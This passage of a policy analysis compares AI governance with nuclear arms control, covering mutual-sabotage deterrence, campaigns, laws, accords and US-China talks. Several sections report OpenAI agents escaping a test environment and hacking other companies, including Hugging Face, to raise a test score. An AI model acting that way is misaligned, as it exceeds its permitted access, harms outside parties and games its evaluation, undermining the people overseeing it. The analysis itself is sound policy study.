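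The chance of at least one such mistake grows over time. If the government reviews the evidence every month and has a 5 per cent chance each time of wrongly concluding that the threshold has been crossed, it has a 71 per cent chance of at least one false alarm within two years, assuming the mistakes are independent.

Uncertainty causes less trouble for nuclear retaliation than for deterring AI development because the evidence of a launch arrives abruptly. The chance that missiles are on their way is close to zero before a launch and quickly approaches certainty after one, so a state that retaliates at 20 per cent confidence would usually make the same decision as one that waits for 80 per cent. There have been dangerous false alarms, but officers could often dismiss them within minutes when no missiles arrived, whereas a data centre can remain under suspicion for months.

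Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments could also miss a real breakthrough. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm is harder to see, and DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. The article also describes a spiral in which each side fears an imminent attack and decides to attack first. Hendrycks edits AI Frontiers and his centre pays for it, so this criticism comes from a magazine in the MAIM camp.

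### Would the threat stop anyone?

RAND's first response appeared within days of the strategy. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) objected that a government loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or rivals sabotage it. If so, it may as well try, because trying leaves some chance of success.

David Abecassis, writing for himself and not for MIRI as a whole, makes a related criticism in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025). He distinguishes deterrence by denial, which convinces an opponent that an action will fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the opponent worse off even if the action succeeds. Sabotage is a form of denial, and he doubts it would be effective enough. Developers can restore earlier versions of their work and rebuild what they lose. The cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges probably affected only about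 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached. In the war games Abecassis has seen, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both continue, but more slowly.

If sabotage only delays AI development, a determined government will stop only if it fears something worse, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI, which are much more likely to start a war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that better defences could also lead to more dangerous threats. If AI projects became very hard to sabotage, rivals would have to rely on threatening missile strikes, and deterrence would become dangerously unstable.

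Hendrycks and Khoja answered that MAIM could be useful even against a government that refused to give up. The government would have to spend money and time protecting its project, which would slow it down. Rivals could encourage it to use safer methods by directing their threats at the riskiest ones. If it still resisted every demand for openness, they would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja make a reasonable case that MAIM could delay a project, but they largely concede the critics' point, because sabotage alone would not stop a determined government, though the prospect of a wider conflict might.

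The threat also has to be believable. Mazarr and his RAND colleagues argued that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney added that a country threatened with sabotage could deter the saboteurs. In 2018 the first Trump administration declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that declaration before attacking an American data centre.

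Critics most often complain that MAIM has no clear red line. Hendrycks and his colleagues suggested "intelligence recursion" as one, meaning AI systems carrying out AI research without human help. But companies can approach full automation in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Even people with good access find it hard to judge how far a company has automated its research, as METR's review of Anthropic's July models showed.

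Abecassis also thought that recursion might lead to superintelligence too quickly for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja replied that most projections put the time at months to years, and that a red line need not be precise. The United States has never said exactly how damaging a cyberattack would have to be to bring nuclear retaliation, and no one has taken down its power grid. That example shows that a vague threat can prevent an extreme act, but it is less helpful for AI research, where every advance is a small step beyond what rivals have already tolerated.

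Inspections could make the red line clearer, and Hendrycks and his colleagues hoped that the threat of sabotage would persuade governments to accept them. Abecassis found this circular, because a government needs the information from inspections to know when to carry out the threat. He would put the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Rivals could monitor those more easily, but governments would have to give up more of AI's benefits.

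By September 2025, Hendrycks and Khoja were describing MAIM as a way to hold off superintelligence "for some years" until governments could rely on verification. This aim is more modest and more believable, and it fits estimates that full checks on data centres would take about five years to develop. They also argued that poor information and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it does not show that announcing threats would make the race safer than keeping quiet.

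So far, governments have not behaved as the argument predicts. Abecassis asked in 2025 why nobody was openly threatening AI projects, when export controls were the only visible attempt to slow a rival. Mazarr suggests that neither Washington nor Beijing yet expects a sudden and decisive defeat. American leaders think they are ahead and can stay ahead, while Chinese experts tend to see a gradual contest in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model.

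### Does the race leave any room for deterrence?

*The Nuclear Fallacy* (2026), from Australia's Lowy Institute, objects more broadly to nuclear-style deterrence, not to MAIM by name. It argues that nuclear weapons produced a stalemate, but the first country with general AI might disable its rival's ability to respond, leaving the loser no second strike. That prospect would put both countries in a "suicide region", where they know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of losing, and so release it before it is ready.

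MAIM's supporters could answer that a rival can act before the winner finishes. The essay also assumes that governments consider defeat about as bad as extinction, which matches complete enmity in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. Governments that see extinction as worse may have reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses game theory to argue that, under certain conditions, a moratorium on superintelligence is in a state's own interest.

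For example, suppose a government values dominating the world at 1, a lasting balance of power at 0.7 and a disaster at 0. If its rival has stopped, racing alone is worthwhile only when the chance of disaster is below 30 per cent. Above that, neither government gains by breaking a moratorium. But if one is already racing, the other may prefer to race too, so each needs evidence that its rival has stopped.

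### Protecting AI projects instead

Mazarr proposes an alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence, keep up with China, and make both its AI industry and the rest of society harder to damage. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many uneven steps, so no single moment would give one country complete control. Another RAND paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also proposes discouraging conflict by making AI systems and their suppliers more resilient.

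These plans conflict with MAIM over what to do with data centres. Mazarr wants to disperse, hide and defend them. MAIM works better when rivals can see and reach them, and Delaney notes that its supporters might build them far from cities and deliberately keep their security below the highest of RAND's five levels. But it would be hard to persuade an American company to let China steal its models, especially when keeping the United States competitive is part of the same strategy.

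Resilience would reduce the temptation to attack during a crisis, but hidden data centres would be harder for treaty inspectors to find. Resilience also does less about unfriendly AI, because a well-defended project can still build a system its makers cannot control. Mazarr's plan includes work on alignment and control, but nothing in it forces a careless developer to stop.

### Could a large AI lead undo nuclear deterrence?

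The fear of domination behind MAIM depends on whether superintelligence could overcome nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that this question matters more than who builds general AI first. They reason that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives, and that everyone is in danger if it fails, whoever wins.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* offers a way to see what AI would have to change. In this 2025 model, π is the chance that a first strike destroys all the enemy's weapons, *D* is the damage from retaliation, and *I* is the cost of making the strike. Attacking pays only if the prize is worth more than

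(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) ÷ π.

Leaving out *I*, a strike with a 1 per cent chance of complete success makes sense only if the prize is worth 99 times the damage from retaliation. At 50 per cent the prize need only equal the damage, and at 90 per cent it need only be a ninth as large.

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) thinks AI could raise that chance by the mid-2030s. An attacker would have to find submarines and mobile launchers, destroy missile silos, prevent a launch during the attack, stop any missiles that survived, and overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. He thinks these tasks have mainly been too expensive rather than impossible. More accurate missiles with smaller warheads might also reduce deaths from tens of millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo.

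His main argument is about relative costs. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender loses a spending race. If AI does most of the design and engineering, interceptors might cost $100,000, which would give the defender the advantage. But that is a hundredfold reduction, and Pimpale predicts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper, which would bring the interceptor to $1 million, the same price as the missile.

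Even a tenfold cut in costs would be difficult. At the two rocket companies whose accounts Pimpale examines, research and administration make up between about half and 70 per cent of spending. If AI did all of that work at no cost, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Any further savings would have to come from manufacturing, which includes some office work but also materials and physical labour. His argument is still a serious warning about an AI lead that lasts for years, because the leader could keep building while its rival's costs stayed the same.

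The sceptics doubt that such a strike could be thorough enough. If a country had 600 warheads, an attack that destroyed 98 per cent of them would leave 12, and a missile defence that stopped 90 per cent of those would let about one through. Goldstein and Salib note that nuclear weapons are fairly simple machines, that nobody can hack them directly because they are not connected to a network, and that seawater limits how far any sensor can detect a submarine. They do not rule out an attack on the systems that transmit launch orders.

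Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, make a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. They argue that a country able to retaliate can still limit what a country leading in AI imposes on it. A summary, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*, gives the example of North Korea, which resists pressure from the United States and South Korea, whose combined economies are about a thousand times as large as its own. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also warn that rapid progress could open "windows of vulnerability" before countries adapt. They want AI researchers and nuclear experts, who seldom talk to each other, to look for weaknesses together.

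If the sceptics are right, fear of domination gives China less reason to attack an American data centre, and MAIM depends more on the fear that nobody could control the AI. But nuclear weapons protect countries only against the gravest threats. Goldstein and Salib expect a country with a large AI lead could still win wars fought through allies or over distant territory, as long as it did not threaten a nuclear rival's survival.

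Governments may also react before anyone knows who is right. A country that feared for its arsenal could let more officers order a launch, or build a system that fires automatically, much like the Doomsday Machine that Herman Kahn rejected in 1960. Either would make an accidental war more likely. Pimpale expects a lagging country to choose between building more weapons, trying to close the AI gap (perhaps by sabotage), and seeking a treaty. Sabotage would have to come before the leader had trained the systems that gave it the advantage. A treaty might be harder still, because a country that expected AI to make its missile defences work would have little reason to limit them as the superpowers did in 1972.

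## What have scientists' warnings and campaigns achieved?

Scientists and campaigners have persuaded many politicians, and the heads of the largest AI companies, that losing control of AI is a serious danger. They have also helped pass a few laws that make companies disclose how they manage that danger. Most of this progress came in 2026, after AI systems had broken out of test environments and into other companies' computers. But no two governments have agreed to limit how capable an AI system may become.

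The campaigners took their methods from the atomic scientists, who met privately with colleagues from the rival bloc, published statements and lobbied governments. In January 1958, for example, the chemist Linus Pauling presented the United Nations with a petition against nuclear testing that more than 9,000 scientists had signed. Five years later, the superpowers agreed to stop testing in the atmosphere, though the petition was only one of several reasons.

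### From principles to a pause

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute brought more than 100 AI researchers and other experts to Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on safety rules for genetic engineering. The AI conference produced 23 principles, each supported by at least 90 per cent of the participants. Under these principles, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and any AI that can improve itself should be strictly controlled. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were among the thousands who signed them.

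California's legislature endorsed the principles in 2018, but they were not binding, and within a few years several of the signatories were racing one another to develop AI. The biologists' rules had lasted because the American government paid for much of the research and soon made similar rules a condition of its grants. AI companies were privately funded, so the government could not impose rules on them in the same way.

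In an open letter published on 22 March 2023, the institute asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not pause quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

No company paused. Musk had registered a new AI company that month, and within a year Anthropic released a model that beat GPT-4 on many tests. The letter had more effect on politicians. In April, twelve members of the European Parliament working on the EU's AI law agreed with its main message but found parts of it alarmist. They called for a world summit on powerful AI, and Britain held one at Bletchley Park that November.

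### Meetings between Chinese and Western scientists

The International Dialogues on AI Safety are the closest imitation of Pugwash, the Cold War conferences of Soviet and Western scientists. Bengio, Russell and two Chinese computer scientists, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, convened the first meeting near Oxford in October 2023. Later ones took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. As at Pugwash, a few dozen people talk in private and then sign a joint statement. In the Beijing statement of March 2024, the signatories recalled that cooperation between scientists and governments had helped avert nuclear war.

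They also proposed five "red lines" in Beijing. Under the proposal, no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek power without that approval, help people make weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or deceive its makers about any of this. No government has turned the list into law. In July 2026 OpenAI's models came close to crossing the line on cyberattacks when they broke into another company's systems without being instructed to.

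Meetings between scientists may have less influence than they did in 1957. Many of the physicists at Pugwash had worked on the bomb or advised their governments about it, so they knew what each side could do. Most of the scientists at the AI dialogues work at universities, while the most capable systems are inside companies.

Besides issuing statements, scientists can build tools for checking compliance with treaties. In *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, Fujimoto and Benz (2026) give an example from the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles. The treaty banned only one of two Soviet missiles that looked the same from outside, so experts built a detector that could tell them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, want AI researchers to develop comparable tools for military AI. They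 think it may be too early for limits and suggest that governments begin by sharing more information with each other.

### Campaigns for a ban

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. This was a much stronger demand than the 2023 pause. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Zhang signed, as did President Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. More than 100,000 people had signed by the end of the year. None of the heads of the leading AI companies signed, and no government has adopted the ban.

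The statement made the cause look less like the concern of one political or scientific group. It is weaker evidence of expert opinion, because Hinton, Bengio and Russell had already signed most of the earlier warnings.

ControlAI, a London campaign group, focuses on briefing legislators individually and asking them to say publicly that AI could cause human extinction and that the most powerful systems need binding rules. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had agreed, including Des Browne, a former defence secretary, who called superintelligence the most dangerous development since people gained the ability to wage nuclear war.

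Support from individual parliamentarians was not enough for ControlAI to get a law passed. The British government announced in July 2024 that it would seek legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. Few of ControlAI's supporters were ministers, who decide which bills get time in Parliament.

### A letter from inside the companies

On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" this work. An early list of 1,171 signatories included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of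 AI safety. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August.

The employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Peter Wildeford, the critic of mutual sabotage, who had talked to many of them and said they did not want a pause but wanted to be able to have one. Their request was much smaller than the one in the 2023 letter, which partly explains why so many senior people could sign it.

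Several warnings have compared AI to nuclear technology. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that AI's ability to create better AI could reach a critical point, like a runaway chain reaction. Yudkowsky had made the same argument in 2008, using Fermi's reactor as his example. Will Yager of Anthropic compared AI to splitting the atom, which also brought benefits and dangers.

The obvious precedents are the Franck Report and Szilard's petition of 1945, in which people who were building the bomb asked their government to hold back. Those documents were secret. The 2026 letter was public, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. That meant signing it took less courage, but it also made the letter harder for Washington to ignore.

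### What is binding and what is voluntary

Governments have passed some laws on advanced AI, but most of the international agreements are promises that nobody can enforce.

| Force | Measure | Date | Main effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | EU AI Act, rules for the most powerful general models | Applied from August 2025 | Developers must assess and reduce large-scale risks |
| Law | California's SB 53 | In force January 2026 | Developers publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days and may not punish whistleblowers |
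| Law | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | Published safety plans; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Law | Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect January 2027 | Yearly independent audits from 2028 |
| Treaty | World AI Cooperation Organization | Signed July 2026 | Creates a body for cooperation |
| Voluntary | Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Countries recognise the risks and agree to study them |
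| Voluntary | US-China statement on nuclear weapons | November 2024 | Humans keep control over the decision to use them |
| Voluntary | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Companies promise internal controls, audits and board oversight |
| Voluntary | US-China channel for AI incidents | Agreed September 2026 | Each government can alert the other |

None of these measures limits how capable an AI may be. The state laws mainly make companies write down what they will do and tell the authorities when something goes wrong. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and its law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The maximum first fine is therefore less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue.

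Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), but the auditors check only whether a company is following its own safety plan. Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* describes a federal bill, GAAIA, under which licensed auditors would also judge whether the plan was good enough. As drafted, the bill gave no one the power to make a company follow the auditors' advice.

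The California law still marks a change, because its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control. American law now covers the institutes' central fear, though it only requires companies to plan for it and report it.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the first after Bletchley, 16 companies voluntarily promised to publish safety plans, and California's law later made such plans compulsory for the largest developers. The summits became less useful. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration.

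China's main contribution is the World AI Cooperation Organization. *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026) reports that 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Cuba and Serbia, signed the founding agreement on 16 July. The organisation will have its headquarters in Shanghai and promote cooperation and global governance. Of the members Stan names, only China is a leader in AI, so the organisation could not limit the most advanced work without the United States.

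The White House Accord covers the companies that matter most, since Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia all signed. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' abilities and alignment, and tries to stop them hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
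3. An outside auditor checks them as well.
4. Independent members of the board receive the reports and make sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and thought the companies should police themselves. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility.

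The Trump administration has used the law to restrict particular models. The export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 kept both out of use for several weeks, according to Nolan, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and offer it in restricted tiers. These orders affected the companies far more than any state law had. But officials acted case by case and published few rules, so a company could not know in advance what would count as too dangerous.

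### Company leaders ask for limits

In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a way to coordinate a worldwide pause. In September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman, Hassabis and Musk supported it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with principles for legislation. Amodei opposes a general pause, but he wants compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators stationed inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A company that built a much stronger model would also wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

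The waiting period addresses the fear that AI will improve itself faster than anyone can check the results, but it would also reduce the American lead. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) cites estimates that American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A single 90-day wait would use up a quarter to a half of that lead if China did not wait too.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), companies would agree how far AI may exceed human ability and raise the limit only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is roughly as unsure about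 the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely ones.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). He published Anthropic's scores and offered to cooperate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error and can gain abilities that perplexity does not capture. Unlike nuclear negotiators, who could at least count missiles, the two companies most willing to accept a limit do not yet agree on what it should measure.

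The proposals have had little success in Washington so far. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, and Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, meaning a company's attempt to shape the rules to suit itself. The Democrats, who will control both houses of Congress from January, are more sympathetic. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) notes that they might pass a bill but would still face the White House.

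### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed that AI's wider risks needed attention, but set no limits on the technology. The two governments went a little further when Xi visited the White House in late September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold regular talks, starting by November, and to set up a direct channel for reporting serious AI incidents.

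Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States and China expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). At the meeting, the two presidents agreed that a human should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement the next day and added that American companies needed to keep their lead, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The presidents are due to meet again in mid-December.

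Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the talks are confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misunderstandings, rather than arms control. The US and Chinese governments have not restrained their AI development and have no means of enforcing or verifying what they agreed. A human in the military chain of command would also be little protection against an AI that had escaped from a company.

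Mahmood argues that there is a deeper obstacle, because the superpowers limited their strategic weapons only when they were roughly equal or when one side decided it could not win and should settle. Some American officials therefore want to extend the US lead over China to as much as two years before making a deal. They hope China would then accept poor terms for fear of worse ones later.

The first important limit on nuclear weapons, the 1963 ban on atmospheric tests, does not fit this pattern well, because the United States then had roughly 28,000 warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The treaty did not limit those arsenals, which made it easier for unequal powers to accept. A modest rule on AI, such as a shared ban on letting models improve themselves without human supervision, might be possible while one country is still ahead, but a cap on each country's best systems would be much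 harder to agree on.

The United States has rejected a worldwide scheme for governing AI. At the UN in September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. The next day, Trump dismissed any international system for governing it, according to Aguirre's *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026). Trump did so again in Shenzhen, where Xi asked for more coordination (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

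On 23 November, at the end of a special AI safety summit in Barbados, António Guterres called for a global framework within a year. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he also wanted countries to share information about serious incidents and near misses. His term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to hold governments to that timetable.

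### How much did the institutes cause?

The clearest case of direct influence is in California. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of very expensive models to guard against catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it but asked a group of experts what the state should do instead. One of its three leaders, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed the center's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. The group's report shaped SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, and New York later adopted much of the same approach. Without SB 1047, there would probably have been no report and no SB 53 in that form.

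The institutes cannot take the same credit for 2026. They had been asking for a slowdown since 2023 without moving a single company. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) traces the change of mood to a series of disclosures:

- **7 April.** Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Mythos model could find and exploit software flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades.
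- **4 June.** Anthropic said that Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the company's code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its successors without meaningful human oversight.
- **21 July.** OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get a better score on a test.

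Altman said that the July incident was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced OpenAI to pause training. The break-in therefore led to at least a brief pause, which 30,000 signatures had failed to bring about. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed their own incidents. The channel between Washington and Beijing followed two months after OpenAI's disclosure, much as the superpowers set up their emergency hotline eight months after the Cuban Missile Crisis.

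Anthropic's call for a way to pause came before the break-in, so fear of that incident cannot explain everything. The company's progress in automating its own research may have mattered more, and the institutes had spent years explaining why such automation would be dangerous. They had also trained or influenced some of the people who made the decisions. Jan Leike, for example, spent time at the Oxford institute and later signed the employees' letter while working at Anthropic.

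The remaining explanation is that the companies are acting in their own interest. A firm that slows down alone loses customers, but if all its rivals slow down too, it keeps its market position and saves money. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' letter, so it was not wholly independent of management. Mahmood notes that Anthropic lost $8 billion on its operations in 2025, and suspects that a voluntary accord could be a convenient excuse for cutting spending.

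That suspicion is reasonable for the accord, which commits the companies to very little. It is less plausible for Amodei's November plan, since a company looking only for an excuse would be unlikely to propose letting the government block its training runs. But whoever proposes a rule can usually influence its details, and a licensing system may burden a new competitor more than a large company.

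Private warnings achieved less. Basu cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The institutes supplied the explanation and some of the people, and the incidents made companies and governments act on that explanation.

### What the public wants

Most Americans were in favour of slowing down before the incidents of 2026.

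| Poll of Americans | Result |
|---|---|
| Gallup, spring 2025 | 80% wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly |
| Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64% wanted no superhuman AI until it was proved safe, or none ever |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | 55% thought it would be good to slow AI development |

The Gallup result is particularly useful because the question mentioned a drawback. Gallup also worked with Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, which wants the United States to stay ahead of China and had no reason to exaggerate support for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute wrote its own question while preparing a campaign. The three questions differ too much to show whether opinion has changed.

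The Reuters/Ipsos poll also found that 73 per cent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society, according to The Straits Times' *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives on safety controls* (2026). Respondents may have had different harms in mind. Communities across the country have opposed data centres because of electricity prices and other local effects, and other people fear for their jobs. A politician could satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about unfriendly AI.

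Broad public support had little effect on national policy while few people cared enough to vote on the issue. Stanton reports a view that voters in the November elections showed they were "unhappy about AI", and Democratic leaders have joined the calls for a law. If they do not pass one in 2027, public opinion will be hard to blame.

### The nuclear timetable

The table compares how long each step took for nuclear weapons and for AI. The nuclear count starts with Niels Bohr's appeal to Roosevelt and Churchill, and the AI count starts with Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI*.

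| Step | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1944 | 2001 |
| First agreement that both main rivals joined | IAEA, 1957 (13 years later) | Bletchley Declaration, 2023 (22 years later) |
| First important binding limit on both | Test ban, 1963 (6 years after the agreement) | None after 3 years |
| First limit on their arsenals or best systems | SALT I, 1972 (15 years after the agreement) | None after 3 years |

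The comparison leaves out the Antarctic Treaty of 1959, which banned nuclear explosions on a continent where nobody had set one off. It also makes the nuclear negotiators look slightly better than they should, because it sets the IAEA, a working organisation with a staff, against the Bletchley Declaration, which was only a statement.

Governments look slower to respond to AI than to nuclear weapons if the count begins with the first warnings, because the warnings about AI came decades before the technology. If the count begins when the public first saw what each technology could do, the response to AI was faster. The nuclear powers took 12 years from Hiroshima to set up the IAEA, while governments took one year from ChatGPT's release to hold the Bletchley summit. National legislation, however, came faster for atomic energy. Congress put it under civilian control within a year of Hiroshima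 but has still not passed a comparable law on advanced AI.

AI regulation is not yet behind the nuclear timetable. Counting from 2023, a binding limit in 2029 would match the six years between the IAEA's founding and the test ban. But six years may be too long. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, the rate that MIRI's treaty drafters cite, developers in 2029 will need only 1/729 of the computation they needed in 2023 to get the same result.

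## Does the comparison with the bomb mislead?

The comparison misleads most when people apply it to AI in general. Most AI has little in common with a weapon, and rules designed for bombs would suit it badly. The comparison is easier to defend for future systems that could escape human control, the kind that institutes such as MIRI worry about. Critics complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from the harm AI already does, but surveys provide little evidence of this. They also warn that talk of a new Manhattan Project could start a race. That is harder to test, but the way officials now talk gives some reason to worry about it.

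### One weapon or a technology with many uses

An atomic bomb has essentially one use, while a single AI model can draft a letter, check a tax return or look for weaknesses in a bank's software. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, who study military technology, object in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that AI is a general-purpose technology and not itself a weapon, so governments will find it harder to restrict than the bomb.

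Like AI, nuclear technology has several uses, but inspectors can tell them apart partly by how enriched the uranium is. Most power stations run on uranium that contains 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons usually need around 90 per cent. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) points out that AI has no separate mode for peaceful and harmful uses. It proposes borrowing rules of conduct from cyberspace, outer space and biological weapons instead.

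The institutes can reply that they are comparing the bomb with superintelligence, not with a chatbot. MIRI's draft treaty, for example, would let people keep using existing models. But nobody knows at what point AI becomes dangerous, and companies build ordinary and dangerous AI with the same chips and methods. A rule aimed at dangerous AI would therefore also restrict a good deal of harmless AI.

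In an essay for *Foreign Policy*, Chakravorti (2026) preferred the nuclear comparison even for AI as a whole, over the usual ones with electrification and the Industrial Revolution. He cited the risks to whole systems, the need for countries to coordinate, and an early period of brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. The need to coordinate is a fair parallel. But speculation and weak institutions also marked the early years of the railways, so they are a poor reason to prefer the comparison with the bomb.

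### Who gives the order

Governments built the first atomic bombs, but private companies lead the development of AI. Poneman (2024), a former American deputy energy secretary, accepts in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* that general AI might change international security as much as the bomb did. But he thinks it is too late for any government to monopolise the technology.

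The political scientist Rebecca Gibbons compares command of nuclear weapons with control over advanced AI. In the United States, the president alone can order the use of nuclear weapons. Gibbons likens this to the power of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei to release a new model, since in both cases one person makes a decision that could harm millions. Most Americans are uncomfortable with the president's sole authority, according to polls she cites, and members of Congress have proposed limiting it. Some other nuclear powers require more than one person to agree. Her essay also covers safety and the Manhattan Project framing, and she argues that command, safety and the framing all show why the American government needs time to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

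Gibbons finds the comparison useful as a warning about concentrated power, but she sees where it fails. A nuclear strike could kill multitudes in half an hour, while a released model does its harm later, when people use it to design a biological weapon, for example, or to attack a power grid. She quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay in which two experts write that nuclear weapons have "no comparable analog to the public release" of such a powerful and adaptable technology.

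This is a strong objection when the danger is misuse. It matters less for unfriendly AI, which could escape before anyone released it. The OpenAI agents that hacked into other companies in July 2026 got out of a test environment. To guard against this, a second person would have to approve training a model or running it inside the company, as well as selling it.

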